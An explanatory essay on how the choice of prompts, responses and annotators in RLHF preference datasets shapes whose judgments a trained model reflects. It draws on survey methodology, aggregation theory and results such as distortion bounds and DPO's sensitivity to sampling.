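# Sampling design for preference datasets: how the choice of prompts, responses and annotators decides whose judgments count

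## How comparisons are collected and why this resembles a survey

A preference dataset records people's choices between alternative responses from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but its responses can still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Developers therefore show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to train the model further. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

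A comparison is one annotator's choice between two responses to one prompt. The prompt is the text the model responds to, and an annotator is anyone whose choices enter the data, whether a paid worker, an invited member of the public, or a user of a product. The possible prompts and responses are practically endless, so developers work from a sample of comparisons, and somebody decides how to draw it. Survey statisticians have long had a vocabulary for such decisions, and much of it applies here.

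### From a prompt to a training loss

When OpenAI released InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, it gave one of the fullest public accounts of the process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps in enough detail to follow a single comparison through them.

OpenAI drew most of its prompts from its Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. It left out requests that came through customers' own products, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, filtered out personal information, and accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one user. Annotators also wrote some prompts, because people rarely sent instructions to the older models and the project needed some to start with. About 33,000 prompts went into the training set for comparisons. Requests to generate text, such as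 a short story about a bear at the beach, made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, and requests for a summary made up 4.2%. Over 96% of the data was in English.

The model then writes several responses to the prompt. It picks each word at random according to probabilities it has learned, so the responses can differ. Most responses in the InstructGPT comparisons came from a version of the model trained to imitate human-written answers, and some came from versions that had also been trained on earlier comparisons.

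Next an annotator reads the stories and ranks them. OpenAI showed between four and nine responses at once because one ranking contains many comparisons. Four responses make 6 pairs, and nine make 36. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. The test measured their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful text. OpenAI told them to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Two contractors agreed on the better response about 73% of the time.

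Finally the choice enters a training loss, a number that training makes as small as possible. OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score r(x, y). A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. For one prompt it reads:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

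The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen response) − r(rejected response))

If one story scores 2 and the other 1, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the first is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is then −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the annotator picks the first story and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the annotator picks the second.

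The formula has no term for the annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that the formula implicitly assumes all annotators have the same underlying preferences. If they do not, training still produces one score per response, and that score depends on the mix of annotators in the data.

Even small technical choices in the loss can change how much weight different judgments get. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were highly correlated, and that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all pairs into one dataset. They kept each ranking together and divided its loss by the number of pairs. A ranking of nine responses then counts as much as a ranking of four, although it contains six times as many comparisons. They did this to reduce computation and improve accuracy, but it also affects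 how much each comparison counts.

The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the loss above but replaces each score with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

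### Human comparisons in 2026

People no longer supply all the feedback. In one alternative, another language model picks the better response, which Liu and colleagues describe as replacing the human preference probability with an AI proxy. This is much cheaper, and they report results suggesting that it can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue. Developers also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs, and returns 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues regard these checks as a complement to human feedback, since they can't measure the tone or helpfulness of a reply.

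Even where no automatic check exists, AI can supply the labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a single automated judge to produce the preference labels for its training data. A developer who does this still has to choose the prompts and responses, and by choosing the judge also chooses whose judgments to sample.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, though professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular ones. A typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a small one costs around $500,000. Buyers want comparisons between responses from their own current family of models, because these work better in training than comparisons between other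 models' outputs. Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, as when ChatGPT shows two replies side by side. Some companies train on these choices, and others use them only to evaluate models.

Researchers also still check automated comparisons against human choices. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies AI judges that try out websites before deciding which is better, and measures their accuracy on preferences by their agreement with human choices. Its reward model uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which is based on a formula from 1952.

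At least one prominent developer now discloses less than it once did. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers have published, found no further information on how OpenAI selected prompts for GPT-4 and follow-up work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists questions any annotation project must settle, including how many annotators to hire, whether to draw them at random and whether they should represent the broader population. It says technical reports often justify their answers only partially or not at all. The InstructGPT paper therefore remains a useful example despite its age.

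### The vocabulary of surveys

*Representation*, part of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains the main terms with a famous failure. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* tried to predict the US presidential election by mailing ballots to 10 million people. Its target population, the group it wanted to learn about, was the voters in that election. Its frame, the list from which it took names, came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. People on that list were wealthier than other voters and more inclined to support Alf Landon. Only 24% of them returned the ballot, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so. From those 2.4 million ballots, the magazine predicted that Landon would win, but he lost to Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide.

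The gap between the target population and the frame is coverage error. The missing ballots are nonresponse. Statisticians divide nonresponse into unit nonresponse, when a person does not take part, and item nonresponse, when a participant skips some questions. An InstructGPT annotator who skipped an unclear prompt produced item nonresponse.

Suppose a product has 1,000 users, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The developer wants to know what share of all users prefer the first of two responses. That share is the estimand, the quantity the data are meant to estimate. If 40% of group A and 80% of group B prefer the first response, the estimand is 44%. The developer asks 50 people from each group. Each member of group A then has a 1 in 18 chance of being asked (50/900), and each member of group B has a 1 in 2 chance (50/100). These chances are called inclusion probabilities. In the sample,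 20 people from A and 40 from B prefer the first response, which is 60% of those asked.

The standard remedy, which Bit by Bit's *Mathematical notes* set out, is to give each person i a weight equal to one divided by the inclusion probability πᵢ:

estimate = (1/N) Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/πᵢ

Here N is the size of the target population and yᵢ is 1 if person i prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Each person from A stands for 18 users and each person from B for 2, so the estimate becomes (20 × 18 + 40 × 2)/1,000 = 44%.

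Suppose the developer repeats this 1,000 times with fresh samples. The head counts will scatter around 60%. The method's variance measures how widely they scatter, and its bias is the 16-point gap between their average and the true 44%. Sampling more people in the same proportions reduces the variance but not the bias. The *Literary Digest* poll had very little variance because its sample was enormous.

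The weights in this example work because the developer knows every inclusion probability. Developers rarely know these probabilities for annotator pools. Such pools resemble the online panels in Bit by Bit's *Who to ask*, whose operators recruit volunteers through, for example, banner advertisements and then sell access to them. Nobody knows how likely a given member of the public was to join. Ordinary surveys can have a similar problem. Refusals have pushed nonresponse as high as 90% in some commercial telephone polls, and the true inclusion probabilities there are also unknown.

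### Errors of representation and errors of measurement

Survey researchers group all these problems in a framework called total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010) recount in *Total survey error* that it began as a way to examine how the conditions survey organisations face differ from those under which samples give unbiased estimates. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* reduces it to two sources of error: representation, when researchers draw conclusions about a population from the people who answered, and measurement, when they infer what a person thinks from that person's answer. A survey needs both good sampling and good questions, because neither can make up for flaws in the other.

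Measurement error in labelling can be large. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, report an experiment with five versions of a screen for labelling tweets. Depending on the version, annotators marked between 52% and 59% of tweets as offensive, and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. Opinions may be even harder to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on behavioural research showing that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers were skewed in particular directions. Such errors do not cancel out as the dataset grows, so they cause bias as well as variance.

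In discussing representation, the course by Eckman and colleagues separates annotators from the instances they label. In preference data, an instance consists of a prompt and a pair of responses, so a developer samples prompts, response pairs and people. InstructGPT provides an example of a sampling frame for each.

| Sampled unit | Possible target population | Frame for InstructGPT | Examples of what fell outside |
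|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Everything users will ask | Playground requests and prompts by annotators | Requests through customers' own products |
| Response pairs | Pairs of responses the finished model could give | Responses from OpenAI's models during training | Responses that only the finished model would produce |
| People | Everyone who will use the model | Workers available through Upwork and Scale AI | Users who do no annotation work |

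Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. This is decent evidence that the annotators were similar to one another, but much weaker evidence about users, because the fifth group came from the same pool and had passed the same screening. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

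### How far the analogy with surveys holds

*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) makes the fullest argument for treating labelling as a kind of survey. An annotation screen looks much like a web questionnaire, with a prompt and a set of possible answers. Both labelling and surveys need answers that capture what people really judge, from participants who represent the relevant population. Eckman and colleagues also expect the same failures in both, including selection bias, which occurs when the people inclined to take part would answer differently from those who are not.

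They concede that annotation differs from a survey in several ways. A questionnaire contains many different questions and ends when they run out, whereas annotators do long runs of similar tasks and often continue until they choose to stop. Boredom and the order of the items are therefore more likely to affect their answers. One person can also supply thousands of answers, which hardly ever happens in an opinion poll.

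Another difference is that survey questions are usually about the respondent, while annotators judge something outside themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual survey model treats an answer as the respondent's own true value plus an error. For example, someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in another. In machine learning, the true value ordinarily belongs to the item, and disagreement between annotators counts as error, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an annotator's stable habits or a passing distraction. The paper extends its model to tasks in which each annotator can have a different true answer.

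How closely preference data resembles an opinion survey depends a lot on the instructions given to annotators. OpenAI told its annotators to work out what the author of the prompt wanted, which suggests that their judgments could be right or wrong. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries ranked responses by their own preferences, values and interests, which is close to answering an opinion survey. OpenAI's task is less like a survey, though two careful annotators with different backgrounds might still disagree about what the author wanted.

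Preference collection differs from a survey most seriously in its goal. A pollster wants to estimate a proportion in a population, while a developer wants a model that predicts labels for cases nobody has labelled. Eckman and colleagues accept that the labels on a single item need not match the population's views, and ask only that those views be represented across all the items. The 2026 course gives around three labels per item as typical, which is too few to represent the population on each one.

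Survey researchers want each group to appear at its true frequency, or to know how far the sample departs from it. For training a model, according to the course, the ideal is often an equal number of cases of each kind, with rare groups oversampled. Liu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to depart from natural frequencies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain carries little information about the scores, so a developer with a limited budget does well to look for comparisons whose outcomes are uncertain.

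This is a good argument for unequal sampling, but it does not remove the survey problem. Survey researchers often oversample small groups, but they then correct for it with weights, as in the example of groups A and B. According to the same course, developers typically don't correct for unrepresentative samples. A reward model predicts human choices, so its predictions are always about some group of people. A model trained on the unweighted sample of groups A and B would predict a 60% preference for a response that 44% of users prefer, and it would repeat the mistake on new prompts wherever the two groups differ in the same way.

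The survey analogy doesn't determine which group the annotators should represent. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they leave "population" open. It could mean the people who regularly use a model or the people whom the model affects. A sample of annotators can closely match one of these groups but not the other.

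## What a preference dataset is supposed to estimate

The estimand, or what the comparisons should measure, depends on the chosen population, on what counts as one unit (a person, a conversation or a prompt, for example), and on how the developer combines conflicting judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed model of choice and the loss function, so it isn't a neutral measure of "human preference".

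### People, units and summaries

Landlords might use a model to draft letters to tenants, who have to deal with the consequences. Citizens in general have an interest in how evictions work, and a housing lawyer can tell whether a letter is legal. These groups could easily rank two drafts differently, and each has some claim to be the population whose preferences the dataset should estimate.

The unit counted can matter as much as the population. Suppose 10 heavy users have 90 conversations a week each, and 90 light users have 10 each, so that each group accounts for 900 conversations. If heavy users all prefer terse replies and light users all prefer explanations, terse replies have 10% support among people and 50% support among conversations. Counting each distinct prompt once could give a third figure, because heavy users may repeat themselves. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides from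 the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, gives the example of an assistant that learns from past peer reviews. Weighting by volume favours the people who write the most reviews, who tend to be senior researchers at top institutions. Giving each reviewer equal weight removes that tilt but increases variance. InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user went partway from counting requests to counting people.

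*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user, who want summaries of different lengths. The numbers in the example are utilities, which measure how much each type values each response.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
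| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Average utility is highest for the short or the long summary. A majority vote selects the medium one, which beats the short summary with votes from A and C and the long summary with votes from B and C. An expert who checks the summaries for missing facts might choose the long one whatever the users think. Shirali and colleagues regard the selection of the medium summary as a defect because no type strongly wants it, but it is also the only choice that leaves no type with zero utility. Averaging, for its part, assumes that a 4 means as much to type A as to type B.

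Liu and colleagues mention other possible targets, including the utility of one subgroup, a separate utility for each person, and a robust aggregate.

Researchers seldom spell these choices out. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and scored them on 13 questions. They started from four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the model should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

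The exact percentages may be unreliable. Smart and colleagues report that their readers agreed around 85% of the time on average, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Readers agreed only 64% of the time on the size of the rater pool, which should be easy to check. The choice of starting papers also biases the selection towards methods that use preferences. However, readers agreed 80% of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it meant, and the 91% figure could be off by a lot without changing the conclusion.

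### Three roles for annotators

The right population and summary depend on why the developer asks annotators for judgments. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers don't have time to decide. The population of interest is then the designers, and the developer should pick annotators who reproduce their verdicts. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because its researchers selected annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgments. A representative sample of the public would serve this purpose worse. Random sampling is still useful for prompts, because designers can label a random subset of the comparisons to estimate how often the annotators disagree with them.

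When annotators' judgments serve as evidence, they tell the designers something the designers do not already know. For facts, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct, the annotators' competence matters more than whether they mirror the population. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. If most of the public is wrong about the dose, a larger representative sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. For harms, people in different situations notice different ones, which is a reason to include many kinds of people, but not in proportion to their numbers. A group that makes up 1% of the population may need to make up far more than 1% of the annotators to point out the harms specific to its members.

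Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. In that case, the developer wants something very close to an opinion poll.

On the authority view, annotators have the standing to decide how the model should behave, somewhat like a small legislature. The designers follow the annotators' verdict because of who gave it, even if they think it is mistaken. Coyne argues that annotators could have this standing only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably also has to agree to be bound by their decisions.

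| Role | Coyne's example | People to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers do |
| Evidence about facts | Is the medication dosage correct? | People with the relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about views | Is it offensive to repeat words from popular songs? | A cross-section of the community, or good judges of its views |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | A random or representative group |

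Both the evidence role and the authority role give a reason to use a representative sample. Coyne describes proportional sampling as the default way to learn a community's views. The alternative is to find people who are unusually good at guessing what others think, and to ask them for those guesses instead of their own opinions. In the evidence role, the need for a representative sample is purely statistical, so a skewed sample does no harm if weights can correct it. Weights seem less helpful in the authority role, because a group that had no chance of being selected has not taken part, however accurately the weighted figures match its views.

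Authority may also not require a representative sample. Coyne lists consent and fairness among its possible sources, and neither obviously requires a cross-section of the public. Two of the projects that Coyne classes under authority do not reproduce population shares either. One, jury learning, lets the person building the system decide which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions. The other gives priority to the groups that the model serves worst. Authority seems to require a sample whose composition the developer can justify to the people affected by the result. A random sample is probably the easiest to justify, but other samples could be justified too.

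A single comparison can involve several roles. If one response gives the correct dose and the other has the nicer tone, a pharmacist and a layperson may choose differently for good reasons, and the dataset records both choices in the same way. Coyne therefore recommends annotating each quality separately, with a suitable pool of annotators for each. Coyne concedes that this leaves open how much each quality should count.

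### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Suppose the developer wants the response with the highest average utility, counting each user once. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that comparisons may fail to identify that response, however many the developer collects.

In their model, each user i gives every response x a utility uᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and chooses according to a personal version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

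P(user i prefers x to y) = σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

The constant β (unrelated to the β in DPO) sets how reliably users choose the response with higher utility to them. At β = 0, every choice is a coin toss. At β = 5, a user picks the higher-utility response 99.3% of the time when the utilities are 1 and 0, and 62.2% of the time when they differ by only 0.1.

Gölz and colleagues then define the distortion of a training method as

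distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

for the population on which the method does worst, as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the utility they could have had.

Their Theorem 3 sets a limit that no method can beat when each user supplies a single comparison. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. Take β = 5 and a large number of possible responses. A minority of 19.9% values response a at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value a at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When a random user compares a with another response, the chance of choosing a is

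0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

Everybody is indifferent among the other responses, so those comparisons split evenly too, and every win rate is one half. But response a has an average utility of 0.199, and every other response has 0.080. The developer would see the same even splits whichever response the minority favoured, so any method has to guess which response has the highest average utility. With many responses, the guess will almost always be wrong.

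The tie is possible because the logistic function flattens out for large differences. A member of the minority gains ten times as much from a as a member of the majority loses. But the minority member's preference raises the chance of choosing a by 49.3 percentage points from one half, while the majority member's lowers it by 12.2, so about four majority members offset one minority member.

With a faint utility of 0.1, a is about 2.48 times as good as the alternatives. The proof makes the majority's utility ε smaller and smaller, and shrinks the minority to preserve the tie. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so a majority member's effect on the win rate approaches βε/4. The ratio of average utilities approaches

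(β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. The problem gets worse as people choose more consistently, because noisy choices reflect the strength of a preference fairly well, but always picking the better response doesn't show how much better it is.

Theorem 3 describes a worst case, not how often real users resemble this population. Gölz and colleagues consider users who would choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they find quite reasonable for a worst case. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the bound exactly. Its goal is a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any permitted rival. RLHF and DPO can do considerably worse, depending partly on how the developer samples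 the pairs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the Nash guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups of users at once, because a good overall average can hide a group that does badly.

A milder version of the problem arises without a specially constructed population. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses a case where the differences between responses are normally distributed. Standard RLHF then recovers a weighted average of users' utilities that gives less weight to people with strong preferences.

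These results also come from a model that treats consistent choices as the only sign of a strong preference, which is debatable. A careful annotator who always notices the slightly better response would appear to have a stronger preference than someone who cares a lot but clicks carelessly. If annotators differ in how carefully they choose, even knowing their exact choice probabilities would not reveal whose preferences are stronger.

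### The case for average reward

Shirali and colleagues give a different argument for targeting the average. They consider a developer who needs one model for everybody, either because it cannot tell users apart or because it does not want answers about facts or safety to vary with the user. The developer must combine the rewards (the paper's term for utilities) of different types of user. They prove that, under mild conditions, the combination must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. Otherwise the same preference data would be compatible with different rankings of the responses.

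Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards. Suppose type A gives two responses rewards of 6 and 1, and type B gives them 3 and 9. A rule that protects the worst-off type compares each response's lowest reward, 3 and 1, and picks the first response. Adding 10 to both of A's rewards doesn't change A's choices, but the lowest rewards are now 3 and 9, so the rule picks the second response. Averaging the rewards favors the second response in both cases (5 against 4.5, then 10 against 9.5).

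This argument is good but narrow. It excludes the worst-off rule because comparisons provide no common zero, and it doesn't show whether the rule is fair. A developer could still apply the rule by assuming that some baseline, such as a refusal, is worth the same to everyone. The proof also doesn't require equal weights. Shirali and colleagues think unequal weights need strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and they call the choice a social and policy question.

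Given enough data, DPO favours responses in the order of their Borda scores rather than maximising average reward. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against opponents sampled as they are in the dataset. In the summaries example, if users follow the Bradley–Terry model, the medium-length summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each alternative, so it ranks first.

A Borda ranking can also change when the mix of opponents changes, even if the users stay the same. Shirali and colleagues used answers to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to estimate the reward of each option. Changing how often each option served as an opponent could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the third of the four options had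 the highest Borda score, whereas "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Survey options are not chatbot responses, but these results are some evidence that Borda rankings and average-reward rankings differ for real populations.

### What linked judgments add

If a dataset does not record who made which comparison, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any population with at least two types of user, under any continuous model of choice. The developer can do better if they know that two judgments came from the same person, which requires only an anonymous identifier.

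Linking judgments from the same person shows how much people disagree. In the population from Theorem 3, if people made each choice independently, the same person would pick a over another response twice in a row 31.0% of the time. If everybody were indifferent, the figure would be 25%. With only one judgment per person, a would be picked 50% of the time in both cases, so they would look the same.

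Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO. They train an extra model on pairs of judgments, which predicts how likely one annotator is to make both choices. It can learn from annotators who judged two different pairs, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a person would choose a given response on both occasions, and J₂ the chance that the person would choose it once and then switch. J₁ + J₂ is the ordinary win rate, and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of the choice probability across people. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function converts this into an estimate V of the variance in reward differences. The corrected method then assumes

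win rate ≈ σ(d) + ½σ″(d)V

where d is the average reward difference and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures its curvature. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term.

The correction is an approximation, and it doesn't help with the population in Theorem 3. The curvature is zero at d = 0, so a win rate of one half still implies that the two responses are equally good. No other method using two judgments per person would work either. In the mirror image of that population, the minority strongly dislikes a and the majority faintly prefers it. Pairs of judgments would have the same frequencies in both populations, although a is the best response in one and the worst in the other. A third judgment per person would distinguish them, since the same person would choose a all three times 23.8% of the time in the original and 19.3% in the mirror image.

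*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) generalises this. For any fixed number of repeated comparisons per user, it constructs two populations that produce identical data but whose average utilities rank two models in opposite orders. More repetitions reduce the size of the utility gap that can go undetected.

A developer who can get a judgment from every type of user on every pair can use an exact method, which trains only on the pairs where all types agree. Among those pairs, the odds in favour of a response depend on the sum of the types' reward differences, and therefore on the average. The three types who judge summaries would agree between short and medium only 9.4% of the time, but when they did, they would choose the short summary 73% of the time, in line with average reward. The method discards the 90.6% of comparisons on which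 they disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the language model directly and converges to the right answer must discard such comparisons. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the data. This uses all the comparisons but requires the developer to know the types and train several models.

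The experimental support is fairly limited. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction based on linked judgments only in an artificial setting with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. It moved DPO away from compromise responses and towards those with the highest average reward, and it worked better when applied more strongly than their theory implies. They tested the unanimity method on the language model Llama-3-8B, using chatbot comparisons relabelled by three simulated types of user who wanted long, short or mid-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. Real annotators do not come sorted into three known types, so a developer would first have to find out which types exist.

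## How sampling frequencies become weights in training

Each comparison adds one term to the training loss. A kind of comparison that appears ten times as often as another adds ten times as many terms, so it implicitly gets ten times the weight, though nobody chose that weight. These weights determine which of people's preferences the model gets wrong if it can't reproduce them all at once, but they make no lasting difference if it can.

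### The loss as a weighted sum of errors

Suppose a dataset contains n(s, a, a′) comparisons of responses a and a′ to prompt s. Let p be the true share of people who prefer a, and let q be the share the model predicts. On average, a fraction p of these comparisons adds −log q to the loss, and the rest add −log(1 − q). The expected loss per comparison splits into two parts:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

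H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The entropy H(p) measures how divided people are. It doesn't contain q, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted preferences, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Minimising the total loss is therefore the same as minimising

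Σ n(s, a, a′) × KL(p(s, a, a′)‖q(s, a, a′))

over all prompts and pairs. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove this for DPO as their Proposition 1. They describe training as a projection: out of all the reward functions the model can express, it finds the one closest to the truth, and the counts n define what "closest" means. The algebra is the same for a separate reward model.

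Doubling the error roughly quadruples the divergence. If the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.020 when the true probability is 60% and 0.082 when it is 70%. Training therefore tends to produce several moderate errors rather than one large one, unless the large one falls on a pair that rarely appears.

Suppose first that the model can match every true preference. The matching scores make every divergence zero, so the number of comparisons per pair doesn't change which scores fit best. It affects only how precisely they are estimated. If 60% of people prefer a, the share observed in 100 comparisons typically differs from the true share by about 5 percentage points, and the share in 10,000 comparisons by about 0.5. The developer doesn't need data on every pair, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the responses.

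Now take a crude reward model that learns a single score difference between bulleted lists and plain paragraphs and applies it to every prompt. Suppose 80% of people prefer a list for a recipe, but only 10% prefer one for a message of condolence. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

q = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

With 900 comparisons about recipes and 100 about condolences, the model predicts that 73% of people prefer lists, whatever the prompt. With 500 of each, it predicts 45%, so it ranks paragraphs above lists. Making the first dataset ten times larger, with the same mix of prompts, still gives 73%, but more precisely. The 60% estimate for groups A and B was calculated the same way.

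In real datasets most prompts appear only once, so n(s, a, a′) is usually 0 or 1. The weighting then depends on how many similar comparisons the dataset contains. A model trained on many recipes and few condolences will fit the features they share to the recipes. A large model can avoid this error by learning to tell the two apart, but it can't tell two groups of annotators apart if its input contains nothing about who is judging.

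### When sampling stops mattering

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Proposition 28) that the DPO solution is the same for every sampling distribution μ if and only if the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The result assumes that each response can have its own score, and that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, which gives every response some chance of appearing.

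If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same scores are optimal under every μ by the argument above, since the true scores make every error zero and the best solution is unique. Conversely, suppose the same scores are optimal under every μ. When μ puts almost all its probability on two responses, the scores must reproduce the preference between them almost perfectly, because the data contain little else. This holds for any two responses, so one set of scores must fit every pair, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

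Chen and colleagues conclude that more data does not remove the effect of sampling. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the Bradley–Terry assumption. In that setting, DPO raises the probability of responses that are chosen more often than they are rejected, and it can produce a very different model from RLHF.

Exact Bradley–Terry preferences are a strong assumption, because the odds have to multiply. If people prefer a to b by 2 to 1 and b to c by 2 to 1, they must prefer a to c by 4 to 1. This can fail in at least three ways.

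Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot, in general, represent a group of annotators with different preferences, even if each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the annotators give responses a, b and c scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Overall, 69% prefer a to b and 69% prefer b to c. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched those two figures would predict that 83% prefer a to c, but the actual figure is 74%.

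**Cyclic preferences.** A majority may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. No scores can reproduce this, since a would have to score higher than itself. If the majorities are the same size, the sampling design alone determines the ranking. Suppose each majority is 70%, and the developer draws b half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Response a comes first because it beats b, the opponent it meets most often. Drawing c half the time instead would put b first.

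**Limited model capacity.** The model may be unable to give each response its own score, as with the bulleted lists. Gopalan and colleagues regard this as the typical case for DPO, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs.

Disagreement can also come from one person using different criteria at different times. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, and passing errors of judgment.

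They tested the effect on a dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the prompts revealed which criterion applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together, and tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

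| Training labels | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

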